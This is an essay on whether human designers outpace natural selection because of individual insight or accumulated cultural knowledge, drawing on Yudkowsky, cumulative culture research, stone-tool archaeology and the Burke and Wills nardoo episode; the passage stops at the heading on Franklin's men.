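# Accumulated cultural knowledge as the source of designers' speed advantage over natural selection

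## The claim that designers are faster than natural selection, and the reply from culture

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common over the generations when they help organisms leave descendants. Given enough time, it produces things with many interdependent parts, such as eyes and wings, but human designers produce things of that sort in a tiny fraction of the time. A common explanation is that designers have the insight to picture a machine, see why it would fail and change it before building anything, whereas selection works only after a mutation has appeared and its carriers have multiplied. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way skills and ideas change as people pass them on, attribute the speed to accumulated knowledge. In their view, a designer starts with what a great many earlier people worked out, so the time spent on the last step is a poor guide to how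 long the whole design took.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) states the case for designers clearly. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, treats natural selection and human intelligence as optimization processes, meaning processes that hit small targets in a large space of possible designs. A random arrangement of a car's parts would almost certainly not carry people at all, let alone as well as the car does, so whatever reliably produces cars must have some power to find the extremely improbable arrangements that a traveller wants. Natural selection also has the power to find improbable arrangements, but its target is replication rather than travel. Yudkowsky calls this an approximation, since neither evolution nor people have fully consistent preferences, but it allows a cat and a car to be compared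 on one scale.

On that scale he sees an enormous gap. Selection needs hundreds of generations to have any effect and millions of years to produce a complex design from nothing, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. These figures are illustrations; he gives no measurements. He explains the gap by the origins of the two processes. Selection started by accident in a tidal pool, and the way it works has changed only a few times since, such as when cells, DNA and sex appeared. The programmer, by contrast, searches with a brain that millions of years of selection had already improved.

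It would be easy to take this as a claim that brains do all the work, and Yudkowsky doesn't make that claim. A cat learns throughout its life, he points out, and everything it has learned disappears when it dies. A beaver builds dams but cannot work out how to build a hive. Human brains differ in the range of things they can make and also in that their products grow more complex over time, and he puts the second difference down to skills that people pass on through language and writing. He even has discoveries arriving at an accelerating rate while the brain stays the same, because each one opens the way to others. What he resists is ranking these cultural inventions with the brain. Writing and science have shaped history, but in his view they don't rival the brain in complexity, and people overlook the brain because it is always running in the background. Tell a chimpanzee to test its ideas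 by experiment, he suggests, and see how far it gets. (From here he goes on to self-improving AI, a subject he debated with the economist Robin Hanson later that year.)

Yudkowsky and the researchers on the other side therefore agree that culture matters. They disagree about how much of a machine that a programmer makes in an afternoon comes from the programmer and how much from knowledge that culture had already accumulated.

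### What a pencil maker inherits

In *I, Pencil* (1958), a short essay defending free markets in the voice of a pencil, Leonard Read argues that no single person knows how to make one. The wood is cedar, the graphite comes from Ceylon, the eraser contains Italian pumice and a cadmium pigment, and each material has its own specialists. Read counts millions of contributors, none of whom supplies more than a "tiny, infinitesimal bit of know-how". He is describing people alive at the same time, while OpenEvo's *Cumulative Culture*, a teaching page from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, uses the pencil to show how much people rely on knowledge from earlier generations. Someone who had to discover everything alone might not finish one pencil in a lifetime.

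The stock of knowledge is everything a pencil maker can use that others worked out earlier. It includes techniques for mining graphite and shaping wood, theories of why some mixtures crumble, saws and glues, written recipes, and finished pencils that anyone can take apart. The individual contribution is what one designer or team adds to the stock in one project. For example, pencils and erasers already existed when someone first attached an eraser to the end of a pencil, so that person contributed the joint and the idea of combining the two tools.

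Social learning is learning from other people or from what they have made, rather than by one's own trial and error. An apprentice who watches a pencil maker at work is learning socially, and so is a competitor who cuts open a pencil from a shop. A child who finds out alone which burnt sticks leave the darkest mark is learning by trial and error.

Cumulative culture is the build-up over generations, through social learning, of improvements that no one could have invented alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello called the mechanism a "ratchet effect", after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone makes an improvement, others copy it, perhaps without change for many generations, and the next improver starts from there instead of from the beginning. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) list four core requirements: someone changes a behaviour or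 a product, others pick up the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats.

Homing pigeons can improve a route over generations by learning from one another. In an experiment described by Mesoudi and Thornton, Sasaki and Biro paired a bird that knew a route with a naive partner, then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird. After five generations, the pairs flew shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that had repeated the journey. But the pigeons were improving one thing towards a fixed optimum. The argument about human designers concerns a more demanding kind of accumulation, which is open-ended and yields things that no single inventor could produce alone.

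Suppose that ninety-five of the hundred parts in Yudkowsky's machine are standard and the programmer thinks up the other five in an afternoon. Crediting the programmer with all hundred overstates their speed twentyfold. Yet five new working parts in an afternoon would still be very fast next to natural selection, so a large inherited share doesn't remove the advantage by itself. The reply from culture must also claim that without the ninety-five, the same person would have taken years to find any of the five, or would never have found them. If the designer and the inherited stock depend on each other like that, there may be no unique way to split the credit, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area is due to its length. We can still ask what happens to the design when only the stock or only the designer changes.

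### The reply, strong and moderate

The strong form of the reply is that individuals add almost nothing. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology*, "People don't invent complex tools, populations do". They adapt Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, describing most innovators as very small people standing on a vast pyramid of other very small people.

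Boyd and colleagues give the axe as a simple example. The trade axes that Europeans brought to North America in the seventeenth century had a small rounded poll, the blunt end opposite the blade, which made them badly balanced and nearly useless as hammers. During the eighteenth century, North American blacksmiths developed a heavier, flat poll. This modest change took about a century to arise and spread. The ship's rudder took more than five hundred years. Boyd and colleagues think it likely that the rudder hinged to the sternpost originated in the Baltic when somebody combined the fixed rudder of Norse trading ships with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. The first large ships to carry it steered poorly because the rudder sat in the turbulent water behind a blunt stern, and shipbuilders spent the next few centuries adding masts and reshaping sterns to suit it.

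Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, generalise from such histories. They argue that innovation comes mainly from luck, the recombination of existing ideas, and small improvements, and that it no more needs "heroic geniuses" than a thought needs one particular neuron. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, add that people who partly understand how a thing works can improve it a little, but that big leaps usually come from accidents and new combinations rather than from reasoning about causes.

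Some of the same researchers hold a moderate form, in which individuals make a real contribution but only by building on a large stock of accumulated knowledge. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, give individual intelligence a key role, since people have to invent variants and choose among them. They argue that fairly weak intelligence, when a whole population applies it generation after generation, can produce things far more sophisticated than one genius could. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a string of inferior versions. Muthukrishna also accepts that raw skill varies. In a London School of Economics press release, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), he attributes the difference between a Steve Jobs and an unknown to exposure to new and different ideas.

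Neither form casts doubt on the speed of human design. Boyd and colleagues cite work by Charles Perreault, who collected 573 cases of change in artefacts from the archaeological record, mainly in North America, and compared them with rates of change in fossils. Other things equal, the dimensions of pots, projectile points and houses changed about fifty times as much per generation as those of jaws, molars and thigh bones. This comparison is between whole populations, so it doesn't separate the effect of the designers from that of their stock of knowledge. It also measures changes in size, so it doesn't directly test Yudkowsky's afternoon example, which is about new machinery.

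### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The dispute is older in anthropology, where the puzzle is how one species of tropical ape came to live almost everywhere. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010). The cognitive niche hypothesis is that complex technology comes mainly from superior human reasoning about causes. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other animals overcome those defences by evolving better weapons or livers, while people devise traps or ways of cooking out the poison, which they test and adjust within a lifetime. The prey can respond only over evolutionary time. Yudkowsky's comparison is close to this one but uses programmers instead of hunters.

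Pinker gives the example of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, recorded by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters identified an active burrow by a cloud of insects found only at such burrows. They smoked it with slow-burning crust from old termite nests, sealed the other exits and listened at the ground for movement. After they had dug several holes and missed the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, fed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker describes the reasoning as partly inherited and partly improvised, and he gives language a large role because it lets people build on one another's discoveries without repeating the trial and error.

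The cultural niche hypothesis is the view that complex technology comes mainly from many small, often poorly understood improvements that social learning preserves. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) is its best-known defence. One of its cases is the kayak keel of West Greenland. When guns arrived, Inuit hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind the boat. When that failed, he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European rudders. The plate worked badly, but younger hunters copied it anyway. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline and discovered that a plate there kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from. Fifty years of further small changes produced the modern form. The case involves individual reasoning, but also a borrowed design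 and a lucky accident.

Boyd and colleagues also object to the cognitive account on theoretical grounds. Pinker and others argue that social learning is beneficial because it spreads the effort of a discovery over everyone who copies it. A model by Alan Rogers shows why this isn't enough. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit *b*, and finding it for oneself reduces that benefit by *c*, so that learners gain *b* − *c*. Imitators avoid this loss by copying someone at random, and gain *pb*, where *p* is the chance that the copied behaviour still suits the environment. While imitators are rare, they mostly copy learners, so *p* is high and they do better than learners. As imitators multiply, they increasingly copy each other, and *p* falls because the information they copy may be out of date. Imitation stops spreading when *pb* = *b* − *c*. Everyone then gains *b* − *c*, the same as if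 nobody imitated.

So copying leaves the population no better adapted if all it does is save people the effort of learning for themselves. Boyd and colleagues argue that culture helps only if it improves the population's ability to produce useful knowledge, and they describe several ways it could. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from a decent bow and make small changes, since about half of small random changes to an existing design are improvements, while large changes rarely are. Or they can copy whoever does best. An Inuit who copies the bow shape of the best local bowyer and the sinew plaiting of the best hunter in the next community may, without anyone inventing anything, end up with a better bow than anyone had before.

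Each side allows for the other's mechanism. Boyd and colleagues say that flexible cognition also matters, and the hunters Pinker describes inherited much of what they knew. Whiten and Erdal take a position between the two in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*. They call the cognitive niche "compelling, yet insufficient" and add cooperation, language and culture to it.

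### Evidence that could tell them apart

One way to test the reply from culture is to look at capable designers who lack the stock of cultural knowledge. Examples include explorers stranded in a place where the local people live well, the first makers of stone tools, who had very little to inherit, and a program that learns a game without seeing any human games. If designers like these get far in a short time, the stock matters less than the reply implies. If they fail, that shows they needed the stock, but not that the people who built it did so without insight.

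Another approach is to keep the stock of accumulated cultural knowledge but remove causal understanding, which means knowing why a design works well enough to predict what a change to it will do. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, somebody had this understanding and passed it on with the tool, whereas the cultural niche hypothesis allows that users may not know why a feature is there. Boyd and colleagues give the example of Fijian women who keep the same food taboos in pregnancy but explain them quite differently, even though the taboos protect them all from toxic fish. Researchers can study the question in a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant starts from what the previous one passed on. In one such experiment, people improved a rolling wheel.

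Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, ran a version with 1,093 people in twelve groups, each six generations long. Participants chose baits to catch fish of different value and left written advice, and the experimenters were more likely to pass on advice from those who had chosen well. When each bait kept catching the same fish, 95.5% of the final messages named a bait and only 23.6% named a fish. When the baits' effects reversed every generation, 78.7% named a fish, and messages more often explained which bait caught what. People may therefore pass on procedures alone when their environment is stable, and include goals or causes when it changes. If so, a tradition without explanations is weak evidence about how people design in general.

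The remaining possibility is to study designers who start from a stock they did not build. In bioinspired engineering, people take a structure, material, molecule or principle from a living thing, so they start from what natural selection has already produced. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict a very large body of mostly human text. How much the designer contributes in such cases depends on how much work remains after the borrowing. If an engineer copies a plant's hooks in an afternoon, most of the design came from the plant, but an engineer who needs ten years of trials to make the copy work has added a good deal.

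## Stone tools over three million years

Stone tools are the longest record of human ancestors' designs, and for most of that record the designs barely changed. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, were breaking stone for sharp edges 3.3 million years ago. By about 600,000 years ago, their most elaborate methods had gained only a few steps. Natural selection reshaped hominin hands, teeth and faces over the same period, so the designers' speed advantage is hard to find in those years.

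On the cultural explanation, early stone tools changed slowly because their makers inherited very little knowledge. But these makers also had different brains from ours, and we can't tell from the slow change alone which of the two held them back.

### From Lomekwi to the Middle Stone Age

Every flaked tool is made by knapping, which means hitting a piece of stone, the core, so that a thinner piece with a sharp edge, the flake, breaks off. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the earliest known site, Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago. The flakes there are more than ten centimetres long. Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025) write in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* that the makers struck large cores directly against a fixed stone anvil.

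Oldowan tools, named after Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, appear by about 2.9 million years ago at Nyayanga in Kenya. A knapper typically held the core in one hand and struck flakes from it with a hammerstone in the other. The knapper had to choose a stone that breaks predictably, find an edge with a suitable angle and hit it in the right place. Cut marks on animal bones show that hominins butchered carcasses with the flakes, and they probably processed plants with them too.

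Acheulean tools appeared about 1.75 million years ago. The best known is the hand-axe, which makers shaped by removing flakes from both faces of a cobble or large flake. By about 700,000 years ago, hand-axes were becoming thinner and more symmetrical, and knappers had begun to prepare the platform, the part of the core that receives the blow. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* breaks the work down into tasks and subtasks. An Oldowan knapper positions the core, grips the hammer and strikes, while a late Acheulean knapper must also prepare the platform. Because that preparation has subtasks of its own, the paper counts six nested levels of action for late Acheulean knapping and four for Oldowan.

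In the Levallois method, the knapper does most of the work before detaching the flake. The knapper trims one face of the core into a gentle dome, which largely determines the flake's outline, and prepares a platform at the core's edge to strike. Key places Levallois flaking in South Africa and Kenya by 320,000 to 280,000 years ago, and similar methods by 400,000 years ago. The method developed gradually. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (Rosenberg-Yefet, Agam and colleagues, 2025) describes cores from Jaljulia in Israel, between about 500,000 and 300,000 years old, that resemble Levallois cores and were found among ordinary cores and hand-axes. The knappers tended to use finer, more even flint for the prepared cores than for the hand-axes.

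Roughly 300,000 years ago, these methods became part of the African Middle Stone Age, in which blades and points were common and toolkits began to differ by region. A maker might now prepare a core, strike a flake from it, trim the flake into a point and fix it to a wooden shaft. One regional style, the finely worked Still Bay points of southern Africa, lasted from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago.

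### Twelve thousand generations at Namorotukunan

Early Oldowan toolmaking changed little over roughly 300,000 years at Namorotukunan, a site in northern Kenya. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,290 artefacts excavated from three layers there, which it dates to about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years ago. Sharp flakes and fragments made up between 79% and 94% of each layer's artefacts. In all three layers, fine-grained stone such as chalcedony was far more common among the artefacts than in the nearby river gravel, so the makers evidently selected it and knew which rocks break cleanly. Unlike later Oldowan knappers, they seldom turned a core to work it from a new direction.

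Meanwhile, Braun and colleagues estimate that annual rainfall fell from about 855 millimetres to under 300. Palms and sedges declined, and wildfires became more common. The tools show no comparable change. The oldest and youngest layers are about 300,000 years apart, or roughly 12,000 generations at 25 years each. In the George Washington University press release *Stone Tools Through Generations* (2025), Braun calls the toolmaking "a long-standing technological tradition".

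The three layers aren't a continuous sequence, and their spacing is uncertain. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, point out that the two younger layers have identical date ranges, and that the two metres of sediment between them may have built up in much less than the assumed 140,000 years. If so, the span could be about half as long, which is still some 6,000 generations. The site isn't an isolated case. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* reports uniform Oldowan tools from visits over 235,000 years to one part of Olduvai Gorge, in habitats ranging from fern meadows to very dry steppe.

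### Counting the steps

*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) examines when toolmaking became too complex for a person to invent alone. It measures complexity in procedural units, the steps in making a tool. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that the sample included 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, ranging from Africa to Greenland and Oceania.

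Paige had set out the counting method in a doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022). It lists 33 possible units, including striking with a hard hammer, resting the core on an anvil, rotating the core, preparing the platform, heating the stone and pressing off flakes instead of striking them. A codebook specifies the evidence needed for each. A unit scores one if the published descriptions or drawings of a technology contain that evidence, and zero otherwise. The Lomekwi 3 technology scores two, one for the hammer and one for the anvil. A unit counts once however often the knapper repeats it and however hard it is to do well, so the total measures the number of different units a technology uses, not the skill it requires.

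To judge whether a recipe was too long for one inventor, Paige and Perreault needed to know how long recipes get without cumulative culture. They took their baselines from apes, from experiments with inexperienced human knappers and from random flaking. In the dissertation, Paige counts two units for chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, which crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, and six for chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, which fish for termites with brush-tipped sticks that they fray, split, trim and straighten. In Moore and Perston's random-flaking experiment, the knapper repeatedly picked a usable platform at random and struck off a flake, with no shape in mind. Some of the results looked like hand-axes, and one, which took five units, looked like an early Levallois core.

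The following counts for each period come from ScienceAlert and Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

| Tools | Procedural units |
|---|---|
| Baselines: apes, novice knappers, random flaking | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives a slightly higher maximum of 19 steps, for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago. With either maximum, step counts barely exceed the baselines in the middle period and far exceed them in the last. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before Neanderthals and modern humans split.

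The date of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. Paige's dissertation, which used 56 sequences and much the same baselines, put the crossing at about 1.8 million years ago, when one technology reached seven units. That is only one more than a termite probe, and the 2024 paper reasonably uses a clearer margin. But the termite probe may be too high a baseline. Young chimpanzees take about four years to learn to make one, few master both opening a nest and fishing in it, and Paige accepts that the behavior could be a limited case of cumulative culture. If chimpanzees need to learn from one another to reach six units, an individual's unaided limit is lower and hominins passed it earlier. Paige also warned that uncertain site ages and the large surplus of recent sites could distort any estimate of when accumulation sped up.

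### Why so little changed

If accumulated culture explains designers' speed, change should be slow wherever the stock of knowledge isn't growing. If each generation of Oldowan knappers ended where the last had ended, a clever individual had nothing to build on, and we should expect short recipes. The step counts fit this explanation well but can't confirm it, because Paige and Perreault infer cumulative culture from long recipes, and explaining short recipes by its absence would be circular.

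Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed what kind of transmission each of 103 Palaeolithic cultural traits would have needed to persist. They conclude that hominins could explain things to one another, perhaps with a mixture of gesture and speech, by at least 600,000 years ago. This agrees with Paige and Perreault's date, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both rely on judging how hard ancient artefacts would have been to learn to make.

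Smaller brains are an obvious alternative explanation. Key notes that up to 15 hominin species overlapped in time with the Oldowan. Its makers included early *Homo*, whose brain was about half the size of ours, and probably *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed relative whose teeth were found with the tools at Nyayanga. Almost everyone considers the larger-brained *Homo erectus* the likely maker of the first Acheulean tools. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares how deeply actions nest within one another and finds the least depth in chimpanzees and more in Acheulean toolmaking than in Oldowan. A hominin that couldn't keep track of goals within goals might never progress from flakes to prepared cores, whatever knowledge it inherited.

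Hands may have mattered too. Preparing a platform takes more manual force than any earlier way of handling a core, and Key suggests that the technique wasn't possible until hominins had hands much like ours. A *Homo erectus* hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the base of the middle finger under load. This projection may have made large Acheulean tools practical, or generations of using such tools may have favoured hands that had it. Key thinks present evidence can't show which came first.

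The same problem arises with brains, on a larger scale. Tools that improved survival would have favoured hominins who were better at making and learning them, and those hominins could then maintain better tools. Paige describes a similar loop involving brain size, long childhoods, cooperation and teaching. In such a loop, the growth of knowledge and the growth of the brain each partly cause the other. Comparing *Homo erectus* with an earlier species therefore can't separate the effect of a better brain from the effect of more accumulated knowledge.

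### Tools that anyone could reinvent

Tennie and colleagues doubt that early knappers passed on toolmaking techniques. They distinguish know-how, the technique itself, from simpler information such as where to find good stone or what is worth hitting. A young hominin could pick up the simpler information by staying near its elders, then work out on its own how to strike the stone. If every individual could do this, each generation would arrive at the same few solutions. The tools would stay the same as long as the makers and their needs stayed the same, because no one would pass on improvements.

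In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) tested whether people could knap stone without learning how from others. Each of 28 participants sat alone for four hours with a granite block, a river cobble, a painted glass hemisphere and a puzzle box containing a reward behind a door kept shut by a rope. Nobody mentioned stone tools. In a questionnaire afterwards, 25 participants reported that they had never seen or tried knapping, though 22 of these had seen finished stone tools.

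All 25 used at least one knapping technique, and 22 of them made and used a cutting tool without prompting. Two participants had never heard of stone tools. One set the glass on the concrete floor and hit it from above with the cobble, and the other struck the edge of the glass against the granite block. They made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes. The 28 participants produced 1,172 flakes in total and reinvented all four techniques the researchers were looking for.

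This is strong evidence that a modern adult can work out basic knapping alone, but it is less clear whether an early hominin could. The participants had modern brains and had grown up with knives and broken glass, and the hemisphere was convenient to break. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (2021) reports far worse results from apes in a comparable test. Oldowan toolmakers were somewhere between apes and modern humans.

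In an experiment that Paige describes, Morgan and colleagues found that people made sharp flakes more efficiently when others could teach them by gesture or speech. Snyder and colleagues don't dispute results of this kind, but object that they show only that teaching helps, not that it is necessary. A related argument is that cut hands, lost time and the effort of fetching stone made early toolmaking so burdensome that selection must have favoured copying. Tennie and colleagues examined each of these burdens and found the argument weak for the Oldowan and the early Acheulean.

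Reinvention could explain the long early plateau, but not the tools that came after it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites experiments in which people found late Acheulean techniques difficult or impossible to learn alone or just by watching. The same goes for hafting, the fixing of a stone to a handle, especially when it involves an adhesive.

The reinvention account supports the view that designers owe their speed advantage over natural selection to accumulated culture. On this account, designers with almost no inherited technique could each invent something useful within a lifetime, but their tools got no better for a million years. The puzzle-box experiment can't show how much further modern people would get, because participants had only four hours and didn't need a hand-axe to cut a rope.

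### What stone leaves out

Wood, hide and fibre rarely survive, so early toolmakers may have known much more than their stone tools show. Key lists bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, and wooden structures, digging sticks and spears by at least 400,000 years ago. These are the oldest finds, so the crafts themselves may be much older. Alex Mesoudi, a researcher in cultural evolution, told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures could have been accumulating improvements before 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace.

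Rivers that carried cobbles large enough for toolmaking reached Namorotukunan only about 2.7 million years ago, around the time of the oldest tools there, so the lack of earlier tools may reflect a lack of suitable stone. *Technological innovations at the onset of the Mid-Pleistocene Climate Transition* describes increased skill and new methods in the Nihewan Basin of northern China about 1.1 million years ago, so toolmaking was not static in every region.

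Stone tools survive very well, so poor preservation can't explain why they stayed simple for so long, though it can hide progress in other materials. Perhaps simple stone tools were good enough. Someone who made elaborate nets and traps might still have wanted only a sharp flake to cut the cord. If so, the early makers were better designers than their stone tools indicate, but there is no direct evidence for the nets.

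### An unbroken line that didn't grow

Key and colleagues take the opposite view to Tennie's on the Oldowan. They collected 91 dated sites in Africa and looked for gaps long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the technique and later found it again. Four gaps stood out, each about 90,000 to 180,000 years long. They tested whether the site on the far side of each gap was surprisingly distant in time, given the spacing of the next five or ten sites. None was, since the lowest *p*-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Combining this result with earlier work on Lomekwi 3 and the Acheulean, they infer continuous toolmaking in Africa from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago, most likely sustained by social learning.

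That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The test shows that the gaps are unremarkable in a sparse record, but a gap of 125,000 years still spans 5,000 generations. Key and colleagues also concede that dates can't distinguish an unbroken tradition from one that hominins repeatedly lost and reinvented.

If they are right anyway, hominins passed on the technique for well over a million years and it hardly improved. Some knappers did better work than was typical of their time. At Lokalalei 2C in Kenya, about 2.3 million years ago, they worked cores with great control, and OGS-7 in Ethiopia has tools from 2.56 million years ago that resemble those of the late Oldowan. Neither case led to steady improvement. Of Mesoudi and Thornton's four requirements for cumulative culture, the Oldowan would easily meet social learning and perhaps occasionally improvement, but not the repetition of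 the whole sequence.

This matters for the reply from culture because it means that passing knowledge on doesn't by itself make the stock of knowledge grow. Toolmakers may have passed on techniques too imprecisely to preserve small improvements, or they may have understood too little about cause and effect to see which changes were worth keeping. If the second explanation is right, individual reasoning plays a larger part than it does in the strong form of the reply.

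### *Homo sapiens* as a cleaner test

Early members of our species are a fairer comparison. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, and for some 200,000 years after that, people had brains close to ours but only a small stock of knowledge. If insight were enough, their tools should have changed quickly.

On the whole, stone tools did not become more complex when modern humans appeared. The Levallois method was already in use by then, and other hominins used it too. Scientific American reports that Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, and that some were more complex than the blades modern humans were making at around the same time. Paige found no qualitative difference between the two species. The examples of new blade and core methods in his dissertation go from Qesem Cave in Israel, 400,000 to 200,000 years ago, to Klasies River in South Africa, 68,000 to 53,000 years ago.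 These examples come from a small sample, so the gap between them may be partly due to chance.

Cultural change sped up in later periods. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether better preservation explained the sharp rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago and concluded that the rise was real. In Paige's sample, the longest toolmaking sequences all date from the last 12,000 years. Several come from societies that could support specialists, such as the early farming villages of the Near East. In Hawaii, a privileged class of craftsmen made stone adzes that few modern knappers could match. These people had more accumulated knowledge to learn from, and more time to learn it, than hunters of 50,000 years ago, though nobody supposes they had better brains.

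Tool variety followed a different pattern from recipe length. Paige also counted the kinds of tool and core at 1,195 sites, using a standard list of 21. Twin Rivers in Zambia, dated to about 200,000 years ago, had the most, with 17, and no site from the last 12,000 years had more than 16. So toolkits could be varied long before recipes reached their greatest length, and "slow" describes only part of what people were doing. Missing evidence can also be misleading. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study by Stibbard-Hawkes of present-day African foragers, who have fully modern minds but whose belongings would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour.

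A more direct objection is that the brains weren't quite the same. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz measured the insides of fossil skulls. The oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls fall within today's range of brain size, but the rounder shape of living people developed gradually and reached today's range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, close to when the pace picked up. However, Zollikofer and colleagues conclude in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens* (2022) that the brain itself has changed little in 200,000 years. They found that the braincases of fossil children resemble those of children today, and that the adult differences appear only later, as the face and the base of the skull go on growing. If they are right, the comparison is close to ideal. Even then, we can learn little about a brain's wiring from its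 outside. Colagè and d'Errico see a turning point towards modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, and nobody knows how far that depended on genes.

Population is harder to set aside. Later people were more numerous and probably had more contact with other groups, so they would have had more techniques to copy and combine. In one model, the level of skill a population can maintain depends on its size. Advocates of the reply from culture welcome this, because it explains how the stock of knowledge could start to grow without any change in the brain. But a larger population also contains more inventors. Ten times as many people would have roughly ten times as many good ideas, so tools would change faster whether insight or inherited knowledge had been scarce.

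## Stranded explorers and the shrinking toolkit of Tasmania

Stranded explorers are a cleaner test of the value of cultural knowledge than ancient toolmakers, because they had the same kind of brain as the local people living well around them but lacked the local knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such stories in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which argues that humans owe their success as a species less to individual intelligence than to learning from one another. Tasmania offers a much slower version of the same test, in which people stayed where they were and, on Henrich's account, lost part of their knowledge over thousands of years.

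### Nardoo at Cooper's Creek

In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior of Australia. They returned to their depot at Cooper's Creek with John King on 21 April 1861, exhausted and starving, and found that the supply party had gone and left only a few basic rations. Their last camels soon died, leaving the men no way to carry enough water across the desert to the nearest colonial outpost.

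The Yandruwandha people living along the creek gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard, seed-like spore cases. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts that Burke fell out with the Yandruwandha and drove them away by firing his pistol. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, he disliked depending on people he considered inferior and had rudely refused their gifts of food. The three men then gathered their own nardoo and lived mainly on it.

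The cakes satisfied the men's hunger, but the men kept getting weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness and being unable to move. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and people who eat a lot of it without the right precautions develop beriberi. Beriberi probably killed Burke and Wills, about ten weeks after they got back to the depot. King went to the Yandruwandha for help, and they kept him alive until a rescue party arrived months later.

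Accounts differ on what the Yandruwandha did to make nardoo safe. The BBC lists roasting the spores, grinding the flour with water and exposing the cakes to ash, and says each step made the enzyme less harmful. State Library Victoria mentions only soaking, and ANPSA, an Australian native plants society, thinks the large amount of water washed away or diluted the enzyme. Friends of the ANBG's *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* says the preparation was only a partial remedy and that the Yandruwandha got the vitamins they needed from a varied diet. The Dig Tree's *bush tucker* also warns that nardoo has to be eaten with protein. If the rest of the diet mattered that much, the explorers might have died even with the right recipe, because they would also have needed to know how to find and catch the other foods the Yandruwandha ate.

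The explorers probably could not have worked out what was wrong. Nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed. Nardoo was also misleading because it relieved hunger while the harm built up slowly, and starving men had an obvious explanation for feeling weak. To find the mistake by trial and error, they would have had to prepare the cakes in several ways and compare the results over weeks, with three sick people and almost nothing else to eat. The Yandruwandha didn't know about thiaminase either, so their method can't have come from understanding the chemistry, though somebody may well have noticed that one way of preparing the cakes left people healthier.

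Cassava, a root that releases cyanide, is even harder to learn about by experience. The BBC describes the method used in South America, where people have eaten cassava for thousands of years. They scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, leave the solids for two days and then bake them. A shorter process can remove the bitter taste and the risk of immediate poisoning, but still leave enough cyanide to cause konzo, a disease that suddenly paralyses the legs. A cook who judged by taste would therefore stop too soon. Cassava reached Africa in the seventeenth century without the method, and poisoning still occurs there, though not always through ignorance. During a 1981 konzo outbreak in Mozambique, hungry people could not wait for the process to finish.

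### Franklin's men and the Inuit

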